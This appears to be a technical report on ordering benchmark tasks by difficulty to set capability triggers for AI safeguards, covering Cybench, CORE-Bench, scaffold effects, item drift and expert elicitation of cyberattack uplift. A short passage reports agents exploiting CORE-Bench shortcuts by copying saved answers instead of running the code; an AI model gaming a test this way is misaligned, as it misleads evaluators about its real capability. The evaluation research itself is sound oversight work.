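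Human completion time is also hardest to use for very long tasks, which matter most for a trigger. METR's suite has few of these tasks, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Evaluators could estimate how long a task would take instead of paying people to do it, but they would then be relying on expert ratings.

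### Expert and automated ratings

Experts can rate the difficulty of a task that nobody has attempted. This assumes they know what makes a task hard for an AI model, which is a strong assumption, since even experienced teachers were not very accurate at predicting how their own pupils would do.

Murray and colleagues needed such a rating for BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, because the benchmark has no reliable measure of difficulty. They had a language model rank the 47 tasks in four ways: by scoring each task's difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly picking the hardest. They combined the four rankings by awarding points for each position, then compared the result with a security expert's ranking of some of the tasks.

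The results of the best system they knew of, an OpenAI coding agent, don't support the ranking. Given three tries at each of the 47 tasks, the agent found the flaw in five. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the ranking, where 1 is the easiest, so their positions add up to 113. A random ranking would give an average total of 120, and a total of 113 or lower about 40% of the time. But five successes are too few to prove the ranking useless.

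Murray and colleagues then used the ranking to decide the hardest task that this agent could solve. Their rule adds up the positions of the solved tasks, then finds the largest number of tasks, counted from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that total. This gave 14 tasks, whose positions add up to 105. They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them. With a perfect ranking, the agent's five successes would have been on tasks 1 to 5 and the rule would have stopped at task 5. A random ranking would take it to about task 15, so errors in the ranking raise the agent's estimated capability. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect and accept that the agent fails some tasks ranked as easier and solves some ranked as harder.

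### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Researchers have also trained statistical models to predict a task's difficulty from its description. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including Cybench, based on results from 497 combinations of model and scaffold. A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task. They then tried to predict those difficulty estimates without using the results.

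Their most useful clue was a measure of uncertainty. A language model wrote out its reasoning about each task, and smaller models calculated how uncertain each next word in that text was. Krsteski and Meyer combined these measures with others, including the length and structure of the task description, and with a numerical summary of the reasoning. They judged the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks used to train the predictor, and 0.23 for a benchmark left out of its training.

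In a further analysis with slightly different clues, Krsteski and Meyer's predictor put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time when it knew the benchmark and 60% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Calibrating the invented 50-task booklet on thirty models would put about 91% of all pairs in the right order in the best case. The benchmark and booklet figures aren't strictly comparable, because real benchmarks space their tasks differently and the estimates that Krsteski and Meyer tried to recover also contain errors. Still, the gap is too wide for prediction to replace testing where testing is possible.

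Ge and colleagues report results that look stronger. On four programming benchmarks, their predictor used each task's description, tests, reference solution and surrounding code. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84 for new tasks, and between 0.67 and 0.74 for a benchmark that the predictor hadn't seen. A model fitted to all the results, which is the upper limit for this approach, scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

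The AUC makes predictions of difficulty look better than they are. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a predictor that knows only the agents' abilities will usually give successes higher scores than failures. Krsteski and Meyer found that assigning the same difficulty to every task still gave an AUC of 0.715 on their data. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave 0.806, though this doesn't help to order tasks within a benchmark. Ge and colleagues compare their predictor with one that uses only the agents' average success rates. Its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73 for new tasks, so they did learn something from the tasks themselves, but only a modest amount.

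Both predictors have the same problem with unsolved tasks. They are trained on difficulties that their researchers estimated with priors, so when every agent fails a task, the difficulty they are trained to predict comes largely from the prior. Nothing in the training data shows whether such a task is just beyond today's best agents or far beyond them.

A prediction of difficulty may be more useful for finding defective tasks. Krsteski and Meyer describe a programming task that agents solved only 9% of the time, although the predictor had rated its difficulty about average for its benchmark. An audit by OpenAI had already found that the task's instructions left out information that an agent needed. An unsolved task may be impossible for a similar reason, and if so, it does not belong in the booklet. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by writing a solution script for every Cybench task,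 and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues accept a task only if a reference repair passes its checks.

### Steps that models must take in order

Evaluators can build an order into a task by dividing it into steps that a model must complete in turn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a practice network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. If a model can't begin step 12 until it has finished step 11, no model can complete step 12 more often than step 11. The order therefore holds for every model, whatever its mix of abilities, and includes steps that no model has reached. It needs no calibration.

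This guarantee concerns how far a model gets, not how hard each step is. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step, whatever happened before. It completes the first 16 steps 44% of the time and all 32 steps 19% of the time. The last step is as easy for the model as the first, but its place in the chain makes it look much harder. A panel that puts its bookmark late in such a chain may be setting a threshold for reliability over a long task rather than for any skill that the late steps require.

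A model that gets stuck on step 6 scores only five, even if it could do the 26 steps after it without help. An attacker who completed step 6 by hand would then get far more from the model than expected from its score.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by splitting each Cybench task into questions and moving the agent on to the next one even if it answers wrongly. In their example, GPT-4o missed the second of five questions but answered the others correctly, including the last, which asked for the hidden string. The third question mentioned the file that the second had asked it to find, so GPT-4o was given the answer it had missed. Moving the agent on shows what it can do after a difficult step, but the questions may then no longer be in order of difficulty. Evaluators could measure both how far a model gets and what it can do after a difficult step by running the whole chain from the beginning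 and also starting the model from several later points.

A chain orders only its own steps, so it doesn't show whether step 20 on one network is harder than step 10 on another. Its order is also specific to the exercise, since real attackers can take a different route. Murray and colleagues note that an attack's stages needn't follow the order listed in a widely used catalogue of attack tactics, and an attacker may use the same tactic several times. A chain is still the most reliable way to order unsolved steps, but the bookmark would mark progress through only one exercise.

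### Asking experts about the hardest task a model can solve

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has come closest to using a bookmark on AI tasks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), arranged five Cybench tasks by first solve time, at 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. The study selected mainly offensive tasks that were relevant to creating malware and covered a wide range of difficulty.

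The experts considered one step of an imagined attack, in which a criminal group creates malicious software and installs it on a large company's systems. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success without a language model. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model's help, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

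Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts to the pilot, and eleven accepted. Two of these couldn't attend, two left after an hour, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The two-hour workshop took place online, with the experts in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each task: half to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes for discussion, and the rest to revise their estimates.

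The estimates imply that the models available at the end of 2024 would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. This range is wide partly because the two groups disagreed about what the tasks show. One thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that solves hard challenges. The other thought that success on the tasks would help only a little, because competition tasks are tidy and isolated while real attacks involve many connected problems.

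The experts' individual estimates also cast doubt on the order of the tasks. The five experts who gave final estimates for both the 42-minute and the 123-minute task averaged 36% for the shorter one and 35% for the longer one, and two of them gave the longer task a lower estimate. One wrote that the longer task was more tedious and needed less creativity, and another wondered whether first solve time was misleading here. The estimates are an imperfect test of the order because they depend on how useful a skill is to an attacker as well as on how hard the task is. But some participants said that reading the tasks from easiest to hardest made them inclined to raise their estimate each time, so the true effect of the longer task may be even smaller than the estimates suggest.

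Unlike a Bookmark panel, these experts didn't set a threshold, but somebody could derive one from their estimates by deciding how much extra risk was acceptable. If a developer set the limit at a 36% chance of success, though, it couldn't tell from the estimates whether to place the trigger at the 42-minute task or the 123-minute one, even though a model that solves the second might be a generation newer.

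Several participants asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. In a Bookmark panel, the response probability settles that question. The experts had no response probability, and Murray and colleagues noticed from their answers that they had made different assumptions. The pilot suggests that a panel on dangerous capabilities would need the response probability spelled out at least as carefully as a panel of teachers does.

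SaferAI's later report extends the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached made estimates for one kind, a ransomware attack on a small company. Their estimates varied more for harder tasks, so they agreed least about the part of the scale where a warning trigger would fall. The researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other attacks.

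To apply the estimates to a real model, Murray and colleagues had to decide which task was the hardest it could solve. Developers often publish only an overall score, so the researchers converted that score into a position in the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. The researchers assumed that it would have failed the other five tasks in the full set of 42, which gives a score of 48%, and that it solves the first 48% of tasks in order of first solve time. The last of these is task 20, which has a first solve time of 45 minutes.

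The table compares this assumption with the pass rates for groups of tasks. Their calculations imply the number of tasks in each group.

| First solve time | Tasks | Share assumed solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 minutes | 13 | 100% | about 99% |
| 21 to 90 minutes | 15 | 47% | 50% |
| Over 90 minutes | 14 | 0% | 14% |

The assumption fits the first two groups well and is wrong about the third. But a 50% pass rate in the middle group could mean that the model reliably solves the quicker half of those tasks, or that it solves each of them half the time. In the first case, the assumption would be wrong for about three of the 42 tasks. If first solve time makes no difference within each group, it would be wrong for about ten. About six of those ten would be tasks that the model solves but shouldn't be able to solve under the assumption. Two of the six would have first solve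 times over 90 minutes, and a trigger needs to catch such successes.

Murray and colleagues tried three ways of converting the published results and found that the three agreed almost perfectly. But all three use the order of first solve times, so their agreement doesn't test that order. The human experts had also seen only five of the 42 tasks, at positions 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38. Any model that reaches a position between 11 and 23 gets the same estimate, which makes the three methods more likely to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached position 20, so it received the estimates for a task with a first solve time of 11 minutes.

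Task-by-task results from CWE-bench suggest that the assumption would also fail for newer models. If all agents found the tasks hard in the same order, and luck played no part, a stronger agent would solve every task that a weaker one solves. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, solved 198 tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The three agents with the highest average pass rates solved 198, 197 and 193 tasks. With a single order they would have had 193 in common, but they had only 159, and together they solved 226. Luck explains some of the difference, since each agent had only four attempts per task. Even so, the number of tasks an agent solves is a poor guide to which tasks it solves, and the Bookmark method would use the score to infer which ones.

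Murray and colleagues say they may run the benchmarks themselves, which would give them results for every task. Evaluators could also run a stricter test by publishing the order they predict for the tasks no model has solved, then recording which ones new models solve first. With Cybench, this would have shown whether first solve time can order the tasks within each group as well as the groups themselves.

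## How scaffolds and training change which tasks are hard

The order of tasks can also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. A task that requires reading a web page is nearly impossible for a model whose scaffold has no browser, but may be easy for the same model with a browser. Evaluators who calibrate a booklet with one scaffold and later test with another could therefore find its pages in the wrong order, even if they calibrated it on many models.

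### Uniform and uneven scaffold effects

The log-odds of success is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero at an even chance, and under the Rasch model it equals ability minus difficulty. Adding the scaffold gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ + s − b + t

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and s is the scaffold's general effect, which is the same for every task. The last term, t, is the task-by-scaffold interaction: the extra help or hindrance that this scaffold brings to this particular task.

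Suppose a spreadsheet task has a difficulty of 0 and a web research task a difficulty of 0.5. With a bare scaffold, a model of ability 0 succeeds 50% of the time on the first and 38% on the second. A scaffold that raises the model's ability by 1.5 on both tasks increases these rates to 82% and 73%, so the spreadsheet task is still easier. Suppose instead that the scaffold only adds a browser, which raises ability by 1.5 on the web task and doesn't help on the spreadsheet task. The web task's effective difficulty falls from 0.5 to −1, and the model succeeds on it 73% of the time, against 50% for the spreadsheet task.

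An effect that is the same size for every task can move a model across a cut score, but it doesn't change the order of tasks in the booklet. The interaction between scaffold and task does change that order. In the example, the web task is the easier one for every model that uses the browser and the harder one for every model that doesn't, so the order is the same for all models that share a scaffold but differs between the two scaffolds.

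### Evidence that scaffolds reorder tasks

The clearest example comes from CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report a particular result. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a corrected set of 39 tasks. It solved 32 with each of two scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but only one of the seven tasks it failed with OpenCode was also among the seven it failed with CORE-Agent. If the tasks had a single order of difficulty and luck played no part, it would have failed the same seven with both. Two sets of seven picked at random from 39 tasks would have about 1.3 in common on average.

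With a third scaffold, Anthropic's own Claude Code, the model solved 35 tasks. Picking the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results would have solved all 39, and Nadgir and colleagues found the same for GPT-5.4. If the tasks had the same order of difficulty under every scaffold, picking scaffolds task by task could not have beaten the best scaffold's 35.

Some of this must be luck, because each combination ran only once and three attempts are more likely to include a success than one, even with identical scaffolds. But the causes of failure suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. Across the three models that Nadgir and colleagues compared, CORE-Agent runs failed 26 times, 14 of them because the agent calculated the wrong quantity. OpenCode runs failed 20 times and never for that reason, but 14 of the failures came from missing software packages or from repeated failed repairs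 that used up the time. Papers with awkward software are therefore harder under OpenCode, while papers with several similar-looking results are harder under CORE-Agent.

Hardy and colleagues measured the interaction on a larger scale, in a study of 22 benchmarks. For the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they split the variation in nearly 30,000 results into parts due to tasks, models, scaffolds and their combinations. The standard deviation of a task's difficulty was 1.03 logits across scaffolds and 0.88 across models. They estimate an 84% probability that difficulty varies more across scaffolds than across models.

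A standard deviation of 1.03 logits is large for a booklet. If the shifts follow a bell curve, two tasks that are one logit apart on average across scaffolds would be in the opposite order under any given scaffold about 25% of the time, and two tasks half a logit apart would be reversed about 37% of the time. In the invented booklet of 50 tasks, 1.03 logits is nearly 13 places.

The leaderboard's scaffolds may not be typical, though. Each benchmark has only two or three, and Hardy and colleagues describe them as a contrast between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. Which tasks are hard might vary less between two general-purpose scaffolds, and more between two scaffolds written by attackers with different methods.

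*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA's second difficulty level. That figure leaves out attempts spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The baseline scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so the gap reflects the tools as well as how the scaffolds organise the work.

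The 28-point gap is a difference between averages, so a uniform effect could produce it. Comparing the levels is more informative, because for the same model, with the same attempts left out, the gap on the easier first level was only 3 points. Part of this contrast arises because the same improvement adds fewer percentage points when scores are already near the top of the scale. But a scaffold that mostly helps with hard questions would also bring them closer in difficulty to the easy ones, making it more likely that some questions swap places in the order.

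Starace also tried to predict an interaction between scaffold and task type. Before collecting data, he registered the hypothesis that a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting would do best on tasks that involve reading files, but it did not. Although one failed prediction proves little, it suggests that evaluators may struggle to work out from a task's description which scaffolds will make it easier.

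### Why averages can look additive

Other results seem to support a simple sum of model and scaffold. In the programming study described earlier, Ge and colleagues gave each model and each scaffold a single ability, added the two, and subtracted the task's difficulty, which is the formula above without t. They then predicted results for pairings of model and scaffold that were left out of the fit, though it included each model and each scaffold in other pairings. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the AUC was 0.930, against 0.852 for a method that used only each task's average success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it was 0.923 against 0.839.

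These predictions are good, but they don't test whether tasks keep their order. Ge and colleagues compare them with an upper limit, 0.949 and 0.935, from a statistical model fitted to all the results. Like the predictions, that model assumes each task has a single difficulty, whatever the scaffold. The small gap between prediction and limit therefore shows that a pairing's overall ability is close to the sum of its parts, but not how much better a model with a separate difficulty for each scaffold would do.

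The AUC also hardly changes between very different theories of how a scaffold helps a model. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of the two abilities with the larger of the two, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 0.939 to 0.937. Using the smaller also gave 0.937.

Hardy and colleagues' estimates show how both sets of findings can be right. In their combined analysis, the model-by-scaffold interaction, which Ge and colleagues leave out, had a standard deviation of 0.36 logits across the whole leaderboard, with a further 0.55 specific to each benchmark. The task-by-scaffold interaction was larger, at 1.03. A scaffold can therefore reorder much of the booklet while barely changing the overall score, because the shifts in individual tasks largely average out. If a scaffold shifts each of 50 tasks independently with a standard deviation of 1.03, the average shift has a standard deviation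 of 0.15. With 500 tasks, it is 0.05.

Another finding of stable results has the same limitation. Starace reports that Ndzomga tested 33 scaffolds with more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made predicted scores less accurate but left the rank order of the agents stable. This helps anyone who ranks agents, but a panel needs the rank order of the tasks.

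We can learn little about individual tasks from even a large change in the total score. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with one scaffold and 99% with another that has a better memory. The second scaffold could have made every puzzle easier by the same amount, or it could have helped only on puzzles where the model had been losing track of its earlier moves. At 99%, there are also almost no failures left from which to estimate an order of difficulty.

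### A coefficient for the order of tasks

Hardy and colleagues calculate several reliability coefficients, but none concerns the order of tasks. The one most relevant to scaffolds measures whether two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95 respectively.

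A coefficient like this can't be applied to a booklet that lists tasks in order of difficulty. When two models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold, the scaffold's help on each task goes to both models, so it cancels out when they are compared. A leaderboard can therefore safely ignore this variation, even though it disturbs the order of tasks.

The coefficient for a booklet follows from the same method with tasks in place of models. Suppose nM models each attempt every task with each of nA scaffolds, and the evaluators estimate a task's difficulty by averaging over all those results on the log-odds scale. The general strength of the models and scaffolds is the same for every task, so it cancels. What remains in each task's average is

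- its true difficulty, which varies between tasks with variance σ²I (σ² here is a variance, unrelated to the S-shaped function σ)
- the quirks of individual models on that task, with variance σ²IM, averaged over nM models
- the quirks of individual scaffolds on that task, with variance σ²IA, averaged over nA scaffolds
- everything else, including luck, with variance σ²e, averaged over all nM × nA results.

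Averaging over n independent quirks divides their variance by n. The share of the variation in estimated difficulty that reflects true difficulty is therefore

σ²I / (σ²I + σ²IM/nM + σ²IA/nA + σ²e/(nM·nA))

A value of 1 means that a new set of models and scaffolds would reproduce the order exactly. Adding models reduces the second and fourth terms, which have the number of models in their denominators, but does not change the third term, σ²IA/nA.

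Hardy and colleagues publish the standard deviations that this formula needs: 2.41 for tasks within a benchmark, 0.88 for task and model, and 1.03 for task and scaffold. Their residual variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, the standard value for pass/fail results on this scale. Squaring the standard deviations and inserting them gives these coefficients:

| Models | 1 scaffold | 2 scaffolds | 5 scaffolds |
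|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Ten models with two scaffolds give a more reliable order than any number of models with one scaffold. More scaffolds also help when the number of results is fixed. Thirty results per task give a coefficient of 0.83 if they come from 30 models with one scaffold, and 0.91 if they come from ten models with three scaffolds. If task difficulties follow a bell curve, about 14% of task pairs are in the wrong order in the first case and about 9% in the second.

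Much of the coefficient of 0.83 comes from the wide range of difficulty in these benchmarks. The 50 tasks in the invented booklet span only 4 logits, so their variance is 1.39 instead of 5.81. With the same interactions, 30 models and one scaffold would give a coefficient of 0.54, and an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 0.57. Using five scaffolds with 30 models would raise it to 0.84. These figures slightly overstate reliability for tasks that nearly every model fails, because the formula gives every task the same residual variance, whereas a very hard task yields less information per attempt.

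The size of the problem varies widely between benchmarks. The last column of this table gives the highest coefficient that one scaffold could reach with an unlimited number of models, calculated from Hardy and colleagues' separate analysis of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Variation due to tasks | Variation due to task and scaffold together | Ceiling with one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 37.2% | 16.3% | 0.70 |
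| AssistantBench | 33.1% | 13.7% | 0.71 |
| τ-bench Airline | 24.4% | 10.1% | 0.71 |
| USACO | 45.0% | 17.2% | 0.72 |
| GAIA | 28.0% | 3.6% | 0.89 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 41.3% | 4.6% | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 27.7% | 2.6% | 0.91 |
| SciCode | 71.8% | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 36.2% | 0.5% | 0.99 |

With so few scaffolds, each row is a rough estimate. The USACO estimate is the weakest, because only one of its 13 models ran with both scaffolds. The two web benchmarks, AssistantBench and Online-Mind2Web, are at the bottom, which makes sense if scaffolds differ most in how they operate a browser. But USACO, which consists of competitive programming problems, is almost as low and doesn't fit that explanation.

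CORE-Bench Hard has the highest ceiling, which is surprising because Nadgir and colleagues found that scaffolds disagreed on an updated version of the same benchmark. The two studies may measure different things. Hardy and colleagues' interaction term includes only the help that a scaffold gives to models in general on a task. If a task is hard only for Claude Opus 4.5 and only under OpenCode, their analysis leaves that effect in the residual with luck, because few combinations in their data ran more than once. Nadgir and colleagues also looked at strong models with few failures and used some different scaffolds. Averaged over many models, CORE-Bench's order of difficulty looks nearly independent of the scaffold, but for a particular strong model the scaffold seems to determine which tasks it fails.

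### Choosing scaffolds for the calibration

Evaluators could use one fixed scaffold for everything. The interaction between task and scaffold then becomes part of each task's difficulty, and the order is very reliable for that scaffold. With the leaderboard's variances and 30 models, the coefficient rises from 0.83 to 0.98. Schools do much the same when they fix a test's time limit and ban calculators.

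The order holds only for the chosen scaffold. On the leaderboard's figures, switching to another scaffold would reverse the order of about 18% of all pairs of tasks. A scaffold can also suit one model and handicap another. In Nadgir and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 36 with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 solved only 20 with CORE-Agent, but 37 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold. Evaluators who had settled on CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4. The people a hazard suite is meant to anticipate can use any scaffold they like.

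That last point is a reason to try several scaffolds and count a task as solved if the model solves it with any of them. This is sensible for judging whether a model can do a task at all, but it has two drawbacks for ordering the tasks. The first is that extra attempts give the model more chances to succeed by luck. If a model has a 30% chance with each of three equally good scaffolds, it succeeds at least once 66% of the time, so evaluators need to compare the result with three runs of a single scaffold before crediting the variety of scaffolds.

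The second drawback is that the best of several scaffolds gives a less stable order than their average. If shifts in difficulty follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.03 logits, the average of three scaffolds has a standard deviation of 0.59 and the lowest difficulty among the three has one of 0.77. A new scaffold can only make tasks easier under this method, and by different amounts, so the order changes each time somebody writes a better one. For strong models, taking the best scaffold may also remove the order altogether. On CORE-Bench, it left Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with no failures.

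Counting every combination of model and scaffold as a separate test-taker makes the order of difficulty look far more certain than it is. Thirty models with three scaffolds would make a sample of 90, and the best-case formula for the error in a difficulty would give 0.21 logits, down from 0.37 for 30 test-takers. But the 30 test-takers that use the same scaffold share its quirks, just as models in one family share theirs. Once the leaderboard's interactions are included, the real error is about 0.64 logits, three times the formula's figure. That is still lower than the real error for 30 models with one scaffold, which is about 1.09 logits.

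A better use of the same 90 results is to keep the scaffold as a separate term in the calibration, as Hardy and colleagues do. This gives an order of difficulty for each scaffold as well as an average one, and the evaluators can mark the tasks that move furthest. A panel could read the pages for those tasks with a note on which tool makes the difference. But three scaffolds are too few to estimate the interaction between scaffold and task well, and scaffolds written by the same team for the same benchmark would add less information than independent ones.

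### Drift between generations of models

Task difficulty can also change over time, which psychometricians call item drift. In a school test, this happens when a question leaks or when teachers start to cover its topic. For AI models, it happens when a published solution ends up in the training data or when developers train models on tasks similar to those in the suite. Drift is like the task-by-scaffold interaction, except that a task's relative difficulty depends on the generation of models instead of the scaffold.

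Suppose the solution to the task on page 40 of the invented booklet leaks, making the task three logits easier for every model trained afterwards. For those models, its difficulty falls from about 1.2 to −1.8, and it belongs on page 3. The task itself hasn't changed, and it still belongs on page 40 for older models.

If the calibration sample mixes both generations, the leaked task gets a difficulty somewhere between the two, which is wrong for both. The task can also look like an unusually good item. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the strong models pass the task and the weak ones fail it, which results in a high discrimination estimate under the two-parameter formula.

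Calibration cannot detect drift that affects every task equally. If all the tasks become one logit easier for new models, the results look the same as if the models were one logit more able. Evaluators can detect uneven drift by estimating task difficulties separately for each generation of models, aligning the averages and looking for tasks that have moved relative to the rest.

With few models, evaluators can detect only large changes in a task's difficulty. If ten models of each generation attempt a task and half pass, each difficulty estimate has a standard error of at least 0.63 logits, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of at least 0.89. The estimate would have to move by about 1.75 logits, or 21 places in the invented booklet, before evaluators could be 95% confident that the task's difficulty had changed. Even if no task's difficulty had changed, they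 would expect two or three of the 50 tasks to pass that threshold by chance.

Later models can also find a task easier because they notice a shortcut. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of agents on CORE-Bench Hard and found shortcuts in 20 of its 45 tasks. In some, the original paper's authors had saved the answer in a file, so an agent could copy it without running the code. They write that weaker agents hadn't got far enough to exploit such flaws. Calibrating on those agents would have measured how hard it was to reproduce the paper, but stronger agents only had to find the file, which was much easier.

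Developers can cause drift without training on the tasks. Nadgir and colleagues point out that teams guiding their work by a benchmark may adjust prompts, time limits and the handling of software packages in response to the failures they see. To check whether high scores depended on such tuning, they assembled 19 tasks of the same kind from other fields, mainly engineering and physics. Twelve agents built on Codex CLI scored 84% to 100% on these tasks and 85% to 97% on the main set. This is evidence against narrow tuning, but 19 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate drop. The 95% interval for an agent that solved 17 of them runs from 69% to 97%. The comparison is again between averages, so particular tasks in the main set may still have become easier.

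Ge and colleagues warn that a model's ability and its scaffold's may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. Scaffolds and training would then change the order of difficulty together, since each new generation of models would come with its own tools and different tasks would be easy for it.

Evaluators need to know why a task has become easier, because a leaked solution and a real gain in skill call for different responses. A fresh version of the task, with a new target and new details, helps tell them apart. A model that solves only the original has probably seen the solution. If it solves both, it has learned something it could use elsewhere, and the booklet's order is out of date because of a real gain in skill. Rerunning an old open model is a useful control because its weights don't change. If a task has become easier for that model too,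 the cause is the scaffold or the test environment, not the training of newer models.

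## What an unstable order does to a capability trigger

Errors in the order of tasks matter for safety only if they change which models get safeguards. This could happen if chance error in the calibration puts a hard task too early in the booklet and the panel sets its bookmark there. It could also happen if the panel marks the right task but the calibration gives that task the wrong location, which makes the cut score wrong by the same amount.

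### From a wrong location to a wrong cut score

In a hypothetical booklet, eight tasks have true locations from 0 to 2.8 logits, spaced 0.4 apart. The calibration uses the Rasch model and a response probability of one half, so each task's location equals its difficulty. The panel puts its bookmark on the fifth task, at 1.6. An AI model with an ability above 1.6 should therefore trigger safeguards.

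If 30 unrelated models attempted that task once each and half of them passed, the standard error of its location would be at best 0.37 logits, and the 95% interval for the cut score would run from about 0.9 to 2.3. If only a tenth passed, the standard error would be at best 0.61 logits and the interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.8, which covers most of the booklet. The second case is more likely for a trigger that has to give warning, because its bookmark has to be above the ability of most current models.

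The table gives the chance that this error puts a model on the wrong side of the cut score, assuming evaluators know each model's ability exactly and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Model's true ability | Chance of passing the marked task | Should trigger? | Wrong decision, half passed | Wrong decision, a tenth passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | No | 1% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 40% | No | 14% | 26% |
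| 2.0 | 60% | Yes | 14% | 26% |
| 2.4 | 69% | Yes | 1% | 9% |
| 2.8 | 77% | Yes | under 1% | 2% |

Mistakes about models very close to 1.6 do little harm, since a model at 1.7 is hardly more dangerous than one at 1.5. The model at 2.4 is more worrying because it succeeds at the marked task more than two times in three, and in the second case it has a 9% chance of not setting off the trigger.

These chances also don't reflect that every model faces the same cut score. If the cut score is estimated at 2.3, no model between 1.6 and 2.3 will set off the trigger until somebody recalibrates the suite. If each generation gains 0.7 logits, the trigger goes off a generation late.

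Evaluators don't know a model's ability exactly either. With one attempt at each of the eight tasks, the ability estimate for a model near the cut has a standard error of about 0.78, larger than the error in the cut itself. Ten independent attempts at each task would reduce the ability estimate's standard error to about 0.25. But running the new model again doesn't locate the marked task more precisely, because that location depends on the models in the calibration.

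None of these figures include error from the choice of scaffold. If the task-by-scaffold interaction were as large as Hardy and colleagues measured, task locations estimated from 30 models using one scaffold would each have a real error of about 1.09 logits. The 95% interval for the cut score would run from about −0.5 to 3.7 logits, which is wider than the booklet's whole range of difficulty.

### From a wrong order to a wrong bookmark

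Of thirty models with an ability of 1.4, an average of 16.5 would pass the task at 1.2 and 13.5 would pass the task at 1.6. With a difference of only three passes, the calibration would put the two tasks in the wrong order about 22% of the time, or 32% if only a tenth of the models pass such tasks.

If a panelist judges every task correctly and stops at the first one the borderline model would fail, the bookmark lands on whichever of the four hardest tasks comes earliest in the booklet. A hard task usually comes too early because its estimated location is too low, so this panelist's cut score is also too low on average. The bias is less than 0.1 logits when the error in each location is 0.37, and about 0.2 when it is 0.61. It is small compared with the random error, and it leads to more caution.

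A panelist might also trust the booklet's order over their own judgment. If a task on page four seems hard, they may decide it must be easier than it looks and read on. Their bookmark would then depend partly on the order the calibration happened to produce.

Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, tested something close to this by varying the difficulty of the ordered item booklets and comparing the resulting cut scores. Experts with a clear picture of the borderline candidate should reach the same cut score by putting the bookmark earlier in a hard booklet and later in an easy one. The experts didn't do this consistently, and the cut scores differed substantially and systematically. Clauser and colleagues question whether experts can make the judgements the method requires.

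In the eight-task example, making every task 0.4 logits harder would move the task on page five from 1.6 to 2.0. A consistent panel would move its bookmark back to page four, but a panel that stayed on page five would raise the cut score by 0.4 even though the danger had not changed. Evaluators keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones as models improve, so a panel that stayed on the same page would raise the trigger with every new edition of the suite.

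The experiment is only indirect evidence about pages in the wrong order, because it varied the difficulty of the booklets without shuffling their pages. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that experts will notice a faulty booklet and correct for it.

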